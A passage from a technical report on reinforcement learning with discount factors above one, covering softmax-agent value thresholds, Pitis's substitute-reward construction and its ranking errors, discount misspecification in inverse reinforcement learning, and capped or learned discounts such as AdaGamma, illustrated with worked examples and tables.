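We can find β₀ from the slope of the right-hand side with respect to V, which equals the average discount under the softmax policy. The right-hand side is a convex curve, and at β₀ it just touches the line on which both sides are equal. That line has slope one, so the average discount at that point is also one. The agent therefore takes the risk a third of the time, since ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1, and V is about 22.1.

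The example has only two actions, although the axioms single out the softmax policy only when there are at least three. This doesn't affect the proposition, because a third action could only raise the right-hand side.

### An illustration with a costly loop

A simpler example, invented for this report, shows the cause. An agent has two actions. One ends the process, with a value of 0. The other gives a reward of −1, returns the agent to the same state and has a discount factor of 1.2. A perfect maximizer stops at once and gets 0.

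For a softmax agent, stopping has a Q-value of 0 and repeating has a Q-value of −1 + 1.2V. If we write x = e^(βV), the soft Bellman equation becomes

1 + e^(−β) · x^1.2 = x

At the threshold the two sides touch, so their slopes are equal: 1.2 · e^(−β) · x^0.2 = 1. Together the two equations give x = 6 and

β₀ = log 1.2 + 0.2 × log 6 ≈ 0.54

The agent then repeats with probability 5/6, and 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Below this β there is no solution, and above it there are two:

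| β | Lower solution | Chance of repeating at the lower solution | Expected return without bonuses | Upper solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 14% | −0.17 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 41% | −0.80 | 4.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 70% | −4.25 | 4.37 |
| 0.54 (threshold) | 3.31 | 83% | minus infinity | 3.31 |

Above the threshold, the lower solution is the agent's true value, including bonuses. The upper one is false, like those on the cliff path, because at that value the agent would repeat so often that the discount factor times the chance of repeating exceeds one. Value iteration reaches the lower solution if it starts below the upper one, and diverges if it starts above. Lowering β moves the two solutions together until they meet and disappear. 5 is also a false solution of a perfect maximizer's equation here, as in the earlier example of waiting for a prize.

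Suppose β = 0.5 and value iteration starts from V = 0. Repeating is then worth −1, and the agent does it 38% of the time, for an average reward of −0.38. The bonus for having both options adds 1.33, so the state is worth 0.95 after the first round. In the next round, repeating gives a reward of −1 and leads back to a state worth 0.95, which the discount factor of 1.2 raises to 1.14. Repeating is now worth 0.14, more than the 0 from stopping. The agent therefore repeats more often, and each return adds another bonus with 1.2 times the weight of the last. The value rises to 2.9 after 10 rounds, 5.0 after 35 and 12.7 after 50, and it keeps growing.

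The bonus alone would not have this effect. With a discount of one, the value at β = 0.5 would be 1.87, and a solution would exist for every β. With a discount above one, each return multiplies the weight of later bonuses by 1.2 and the chance of still being there by the probability of repeating. Once that probability exceeds 5/6, the weight of the bonuses grows faster than the chance of receiving them shrinks.

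An entropy bonus can also keep an agent from finishing a task even when nothing amplifies the bonus. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) describes a chain of five positions in which an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the last one. With a typical setting, the bonus starts at about 0.14 per step, and the agent learns to avoid the last position to keep collecting it.

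### How horizon continuity removes the threshold

The preferences in the illustration violate horizon continuity. Repeating n times and then stopping is worth −5 × (1.2ⁿ − 1), which is −1 for one repetition, −2.2 for two and about −26 for ten. These values have no finite limit, so no finite utility for repeating forever can satisfy the axiom. Pitis's example violates the axiom for the same reason, because taking the risk n times and then playing safe is worth 25 − 5 × 2ⁿ.

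A perfect maximizer can ignore the plan of repeating forever because it would never choose that plan. A softmax agent gives some probability to every finite number of repetitions, so its value depends on how the values of those plans change as the plans get longer. The axiom therefore has to hold even for plans that no sensible agent would follow.

Proposition 4.2 assumes that the discounted transition matrix has a spectral radius below one for every stationary policy, including random ones. Under this assumption, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for every β > 0, and soft policy iteration converges to it. Soft policy iteration repeatedly calculates the current policy's values, including the bonuses, and then switches to the softmax policy for those values.

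For a policy π, let g be the list of its average rewards plus entropy bonuses, and L its matrix. Its values are then V^π = g + L V^π. The proof has three steps:

1. Let π′ be the next softmax policy, with its own g′ and L′. The softmax policy maximizes the average Q-value plus the bonus, so g′ + L′V^π is at least V^π in every state. The difference between the new and old values is (I − L′)⁻¹ times this one-step gain. The inverse equals I + L′ + L′² + …, which has no negative entries, so no value ever falls.
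2. The values can't rise forever. The spectral radius is below one for every policy, and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so one bound covers all the inverses. Entropy and rewards are bounded too. The values therefore converge, and their limit solves the equation.
3. Any solution is at least as high as the values of every policy, by the same argument as in the first step. It is also itself the value of a policy, namely its own softmax policy. Two solutions must therefore each be at least as high as the other, so they are equal.

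Pitis derives the assumption about spectral radii from the theorem on vanishing powers. The gap in that theorem's spanning condition doesn't affect the proposition, which makes that assumption directly.

Soft value iteration converges under the same assumption because the weights from the section on economic models make each soft update a contraction too. The proposition doesn't mention this convergence.

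The discount in the illustration can stay at 1.2 if returning is uncertain enough. Suppose that repeating leads back to the same state only 80% of the time and otherwise ends the process. The Q-value of repeating is then −1 + 0.96V, and the equation becomes

1 + e^(−β) · x^0.96 = x

At x = 1 the left side is larger than the right, but for large x it is now smaller. So the two sides are equal somewhere in between, whatever β is.

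The slippery cliff path passes for the same reason. At β = 0.1, the high path is worth about 189 to a softmax agent, compared with 182.5 to a perfect maximizer. At β = 0.01, its value rises to about 423, mostly because of bonuses, but remains finite.

Horizon continuity therefore excludes the processes that have this threshold, but a designer who chooses rewards and discounts directly may still encounter it.

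### What the threshold depends on

The threshold of 0.54 depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the product of β and the rewards matters. If the penalty for repeating were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.054. Pitis argues more generally that any claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of rewards.

The threshold also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If the loop appears as ten separate actions with identical effects, the equation becomes 1 + 10 · e^(−β) · x^1.2 = x, and the threshold rises from 0.54 to 2.84 even though the agent's real options are the same. This is a form of a known problem with softmax choice. Pitis gives the example of a language model that must choose between eleven equally good responses. If ten of them are paraphrases, the model picks one of those ten about 91% of the time. Pitis recommends grouping similar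 actions in such cases.

Another option is to replace the bonus with a penalty. van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, subtract a cost that grows as the agent's policy moves away from a reference policy. If the reference picks all actions equally often, this differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant at each step. That constant matters when the agent can influence how many steps there are. In the illustration, the equation becomes

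½ · (1 + e^(−β) · x^1.2) = x

This has a solution for every β. Updates that start from 0 stay between −(log 2)/β, the agent's value if it always stops, and 0, the perfect maximizer's value. At β = 0.5 the value is −0.72, and the agent repeats 28% of the time. So random choice alone doesn't make the value infinite here, even with a discount of 1.2. But the penalty breaks a requirement of Pitis's theory, which ties an action's probability to the value lost without that action.

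A threshold can also arise without a discount above one. Transport researchers use the same soft equation, with a discount of exactly one, to model how travellers choose routes. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) gives an example in which a traveller can make two different round trips from the same junction before going on to the destination. A round trip with utility u has weight e^u, and a finite solution exists only if the two weights add up to less than one. If β = 1 and both round trips have the same utility, that utility must be below −log 2, about −0.69. The earlier illustration has only one loop, with weight e^(−β), which is why a discount of one caused no trouble there.

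In *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, Oyama (2022) notes that the equation can fail even when every step has negative utility. To avoid this, researchers have often left out anything that makes a street attractive and added penalties for U-turns. Oyama instead limits the number of choices a traveller can make. This guarantees a finite value, and it allowed Oyama to estimate how much pedestrians like greenery. But with a discount factor above one, the answer may depend heavily on the limit. In the illustration at β = 0.5, the state is worth 2.9 to an agent limited to 10 choices and 12.7 to one limited to 50.

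## Replacing discounts above one with fixed or capped ones

Most reinforcement learning software expects a single discount below one. Someone whose preferences include a discount of 1.2 could either adjust the rewards to suit a fixed discount or keep the rewards and lower the discount.

### A substitute with the same best plan

With the right reward function, a fixed discount always preserves the best plan. Pitis proves that if an agent has a best policy, then for any fixed discount γ from zero up to one, exactly one reward function gives every state and action the same optimal value as the agent's true utility. Pitis calls the resulting Markov decision process (MDP) the "optimizing MDP".

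Let U*(s) be the utility of following the best policy from state s, and U*(s,a) the utility of taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. The substitute reward is

R′(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ · E U*(s′)

To prove the theorem, we move the last term to the other side, which gives U*(s,a) = R′(s,a) + γ · E U*(s′). Since the policy is optimal, U*(s) is the largest of the U*(s,a), so U* solves the Bellman equation with rewards R′ and discount γ. For γ below one, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so U* is the optimal value function of the substitute, and the original best policy is optimal there too. Any other reward function with the same optimal values must satisfy the first equation, so R′ is unique.

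For the slippery path, U* is 182.5 on the high path, 80 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. Trying to stay on the high path leads to an average U* of 131.25, so at γ = 0.9 the substitute reward for trying is 182.5 − 0.9 × 131.25 = 64.375.

| Action | True reward | True discount | Substitute reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH: try to stay on the high path | 25 | 1.2 | 64.375 |
| HM: jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
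| MM: stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| ML: jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| LL: stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |

Only two rewards change, because the other actions already have a discount of 0.9. In general,

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + (Γ(s,a) − γ) · E U*(s′)

For an attempt to stay, the adjusted reward is 25 + 0.3 × 131.25. The agent receives the extra 39.375 immediately, to make up for the lower discount. We calculate this amount by assuming that the agent will act optimally from the next step on, but the agent keeps it even if it acts suboptimally.

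The construction also requires U*, so one must solve the original problem before writing down the substitute. At γ = 0, the reward for an action is U*(s,a), and later rewards don't count. Even this model has the same best policy as the original, so matching the best policy is a weak test of a model.

### Reversed order among worse plans

The trouble starts with plans that are not optimal. Suppose the agent holds on to the high path but, after a slip, stays on the middle path forever. This is truly worth 62.5, less than the 70 from going down at once. In the substitute, staying on the middle path forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, so the plan's value is

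V = 64.375 + 0.9 × (0.5V − 10) = 55.375 + 0.45V

This gives V = 100.7. Going down at once is still worth 70, so the substitute reverses the order of the two plans.

A different γ can repair this comparison and break another. The table shows four plans from the high path:

| Plan | True utility | Substitute, γ = 0.9 | Substitute, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on, go down after a slip | 182.5 | 182.5 | 182.5 |
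| Go down at once, one level per step | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hold on, stay on the middle path after a slip | 62.5 | 100.7 | 1.5 |
| Jump to the middle path, stay one step, then go down | 61 | 61 | 60.5 |

At γ = 0.95 the third plan is correctly worse than the second, but it is now also worse than the fourth.

No choice of γ makes every comparison correct. Starting on the middle path and staying there has a true value of 0, while jumping there from the high path and then staying has a true value of −2. The two have the same value in the substitute at every γ, because HM and MM have the same substitute reward, 70 − 80γ.

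The fixed discount also reversed preferences on the original cliff, so discounts above one aren't the only cause of reversals, but they do affect the direction of the errors.

### The error formula

Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the error for any policy π that depends only on the current state, when there are finitely many states. Let u be the list of the policy's true utilities and v the list of its values in the substitute, and let v* be the optimal values, which are the same in both models. T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and L is its discounted version, as before. D is a diagonal matrix with the differences Γ(s,π(s)) − γ. Then

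u = v − (I − L)⁻¹ D T (v* − v)

The last factor, v* − v, is the policy's shortfall from the optimum in the substitute. For holding on and then staying on the middle path, at γ = 0.9, the shortfall is 81.8 on the high path and 100 on the middle path. After one attempt to stay, the average shortfall is 90.9. Multiplying by the differences in discount, 0.3 and −0.025, gives 27.3 and −2.5. The inverse matrix then multiplies these by the long-run weighted visits from the high path, which are 2.5 and 12:

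(2.5 × 27.3) − (12 × 2.5) = 68.2 − 30 = 38.2

This is the gap between 100.7 and 62.5.

Because the error is a linear function of the shortfall, a policy that is nearly optimal in the substitute problem is also nearly optimal in the true one, though how close it comes depends on the problem. On the slippery path at γ = 0.9, the true shortfall is at most 2.05 times the largest shortfall in the substitute. If the discount for trying to stay were 1.9, this multiplier would be 24.8, because the weighted visits to the high path would rise from 2.5 to 20.

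The formula doesn't guarantee that a smaller shortfall in the substitute means a smaller true shortfall. From the high path, holding on and then staying in the middle has a shortfall of 81.8 in the substitute but a true shortfall of 120. Going down at once has a shortfall of 112.5 on both measures.

The sign of the error depends on D, since none of the other factors has negative entries. If γ is at least as large as every true discount, D has no positive entries, and the substitute never overestimates a plan. This happened on the original cliff at γ = 0.9, where the fixed discount undervalued the bad plans but still ranked them in the wrong order. When some discount exceeds one, no γ below one can guarantee this. The substitute may then overestimate a bad plan, as it does here at 0.9, or underestimate it, as at 0.95, where the errors from the middle path outweigh those from the high path.

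### Agents that never reach the optimum

An agent that always finds the best policy doesn't need a ranking of the others, but some agents can't carry out the best policy. Suppose the walker's sensors can't distinguish the high path from the middle one. Unless it chooses at random, it can only follow one of two rules on the upper paths: stay wherever it is or step down. The substitute ranks these two plans in the wrong order. With the true utilities, the walker would step down and get 70, but with the substitute at γ = 0.9, it stays and gets a true utility of 62.5.

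Pitis thinks preferences about life in general may be too complex for any agent to act on optimally. One of Pitis's suggestions is that the agent first choose among goals according to its actual preferences, then use an ordinary model with a fixed discount to pursue the chosen goal. In the example, the walker would compare 70 with 62.5 directly and use the fixed discount only to work out the steps. This helps if people can rank goals more reliably than detailed plans, which Pitis expects but doesn't test.

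### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The theorem on substitutes implies that if the agent satisfies the axioms and behaves optimally, some reward function with a fixed discount explains its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Pitis's reward function is unique only because the theorem starts from complete preferences, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

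An observer who watches the walker hold on, and go down after each slip, can explain all of this behaviour with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 64.375, so the behaviour gives no evidence of the discount of 1.2.

The mistake becomes apparent when circumstances change. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one, and a walker on the high path can now leave by a rope for a utility of 80. Holding on eventually puts the walker on the middle path permanently, so its true utility is 62.5, and the walker should take the rope. A robot acting for the walker using the inferred reward would value holding on at 100.7 and refuse the rope. Pitis proposes that observers infer rewards and transition discounts together, but leaves testing whether this gives better results to future work.

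Even when the true discount is fixed, assuming the wrong one can cause errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for standard models of behaviour, an algorithm must have exactly the right discount to guarantee that the reward it infers has the right optimal policies. The paper suggests that a nearly correct discount would still give nearly correct policies. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a small error in the discount does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

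Part of the problem is that behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. If φ assigns any number to each state, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes which actions are best at discount γ. This is called potential shaping. If the observer assumes a discount of 0.9 when the true one is 0.91, the inferred reward may include 0.9φ(s′) − φ(s). This equals 0.91φ(s′) − φ(s), which is harmless at the true discount, minus 0.01φ(s′). The −0.01φ(s′) term distorts the preferences, and it can be large even when the error in the discount is small, because the behaviour places no limit on φ.

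### Lowering the discount and keeping the rewards

The second option is to cap the discount without changing the rewards. If we cap the slippery path's discount of 1.2 at 1, the plan of holding on and going down after a slip satisfies U = 25 + 0.5U + 40, so U falls from 182.5 to 130. This plan is still the best of the original ones.

Unlike the substitute reward, a cap can change the best plan. Suppose the agent could leave the high path at any time for something worth 150. With its true preferences it would stay, because staying is worth 182.5. With the cap, staying for one more step and then leaving is worth 25 + 75 + 40 = 140, so the agent leaves at once.

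We can replace every discount with one without changing any totals if the state also records the running product of the true discounts and we multiply each reward by that product. But the three states then become infinitely many, and the rewards no longer have an upper limit. After 50 successes in a row, the reward for one more attempt is about 227,500. This version therefore keeps the discount from exceeding one but violates the assumption of bounded rewards in the usual convergence proofs.

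### White's way of specifying tasks

White uses capped discounts to describe tasks. Here the environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. A task adds a set of policies to consider, a reward, a discount between zero and one for each transition, and a weight for how much each state matters. Several tasks can share one environment, for example when one office robot has to reach the kitchen and another the conference room.

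Discounts that vary by transition can mark where an episode ends. White's example is a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step. Going right from the third state completes the task and returns the agent to the first. White sets the discount to zero on that transition and to one on all others, so later rewards don't count towards the episode. This replaces the artificial end state used in the traditional description. Setting the discount to zero on every arrival in the first state wouldn't work, because stepping left from the second state would also end the episode.

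Discounts between zero and one can end part of a task "softly". White demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step costs 1, turning costs a little extra, and turning costs twice as much with a passenger on board. White compares two discounts for the pickup:

- With a discount of 0, nothing after the pickup counts. The taxi arrives facing the wrong way, makes expensive turns with the passenger, and ends with a total reward of −8.
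- With a discount of 0.1 for the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi takes the next leg into account and ends with −7.7, the best possible result.

Transition discounts can change a task's objective in a way that a fixed discount can't. A policy can be scored by the average value of all states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. With a fixed discount γ, this score equals the average reward plus γ times the score itself, so it is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Changing γ rescales every policy's score by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. Transition discounts reduce the weight of some rewards more than others, so they can change the ranking.

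Ending an episode, fully or softly, only lowers the weight of the future, so capping discounts at one does no harm in these cases. But the cap excludes the slippery path, even after rescaling.

### A learned discount with a cap of 0.999

*AdaGamma* caps its discount for a different reason. A small neural network computes the discount from the current state, and a final formula maps the network's output into the range from 0.900 to 0.999, or from 0.970 to 0.999 on one benchmark.

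Choosing a training objective for the discount network is difficult. As in temporal-difference learning, the program moves each estimate towards a target that includes the discount. If the discount network is also trained to reduce the gap between estimate and target, it can do so by lowering the discount, which makes the target depend less on uncertain estimates. In a navigation task, a network trained this way gave nearly every state a discount of about 0.911.

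*AdaGamma* therefore compares two estimates. One is the reward plus γ(s) times the estimated value of the next state. The other adds up five steps of rewards before using an estimated value, and applies a separate reference discount. The network adjusts γ(s) to bring the first estimate close to the second. In the same test, the discounts averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states as before.

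Without the cap, this method could produce a discount above one. If the reward is 1, the next state's estimated value is 10 and the five-step estimate is 11.5, the best-fitting discount is 1.05. That would be a sign that the estimate of 10 is too low, and would not be evidence of anyone's preferences.

The main experiments add the method to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses the entropy bonus from the previous section. Humanoid and Ant are simulated walking robots, and SafetyPointGoal1 is the navigation task, in which a robot also incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. The middle column shows the highest average among the fixed discounts tested.

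| Task | Fixed at 0.99 | Best fixed discount | *AdaGamma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (at 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (at 0.975) | 4,130 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 27.8 | 28.0 (at 0.98) | 28.3 |

On Humanoid, a better fixed discount would give almost two thirds of *AdaGamma*'s improvement over 0.99. The remaining gain is still large compared with the variation between runs. On Ant, the remaining gain is not large compared with this variation, since *AdaGamma*'s results have a standard deviation of 1,155. On the navigation task, the rewards hardly differ, but the average safety cost falls from 52.5 to 29.4, again with large variation. In a four-week trial with about a million JD Logistics users, *AdaGamma* chose which coupons to offer and outperformed plain soft actor-critic. Users placed more orders at almost the same overall subsidy rate.

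The convergence proof requires finitely many states, a discount function that stays the same during the updates, and a cap β below one on every discount. Together, these make each update a one-step contraction. With a discount of 1.2, a proof would have to rely on the spectral radius instead. Even with the cap, the guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.999 it takes 693 updates to be sure of halving an error, and the proof doesn't cover the training of the neural networks.

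### Preferences and tuning parameters

*AdaGamma* distinguishes two roles for a discount, and whether a cap matters depends on which role the discount has. If the goal is to maximize a discounted total, the discount is part of the problem being solved. If the goal is to maximize an undiscounted or long-term total, a discount below one is a way to limit the damage from errors in estimates of the distant future. It makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

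One can tell the two apart by asking whether better data or more computing power would be a reason to change the discount. For *AdaGamma*, either would be. Its results support this, because on Ant the average learned discount was 0.973 with the soft actor-critic algorithm and 0.999 with proximal policy optimization. The robot and the rewards were the same, so the difference can't reflect different preferences.

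A discount of this kind doesn't represent preferences, so capping it takes away no expressive power, but the cap can still affect the results. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to collect a requested total reward in a small grid world. They set the discount to 0.997 because agents that learn Q-values with a neural network tend to perform poorly with a discount of one. The agent came close to the requested totals but often missed them slightly, probably in part because of the discounting, according to the paper.

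White's taxi example uses the same formalism for both purposes. The discount of zero at the end of an episode defines what counts. The discount of 0.1 at the pickup is a tool, since White judges the resulting routes by their total reward, and another number would work equally well if it led to the same route.

On the slippery path, the discount of 1.2 expresses a preference, so more data wouldn't be a reason to lower it. A builder whose software can't handle it could still cap it at 0.999 during training, as long as the final choice among the trained policies uses the true discount. Holding on and going down after a slip would then be worth about 130 in training and 182.5 in the final comparison. But the cap could still keep the program from finding a good policy, as in the example with the offer of 150.
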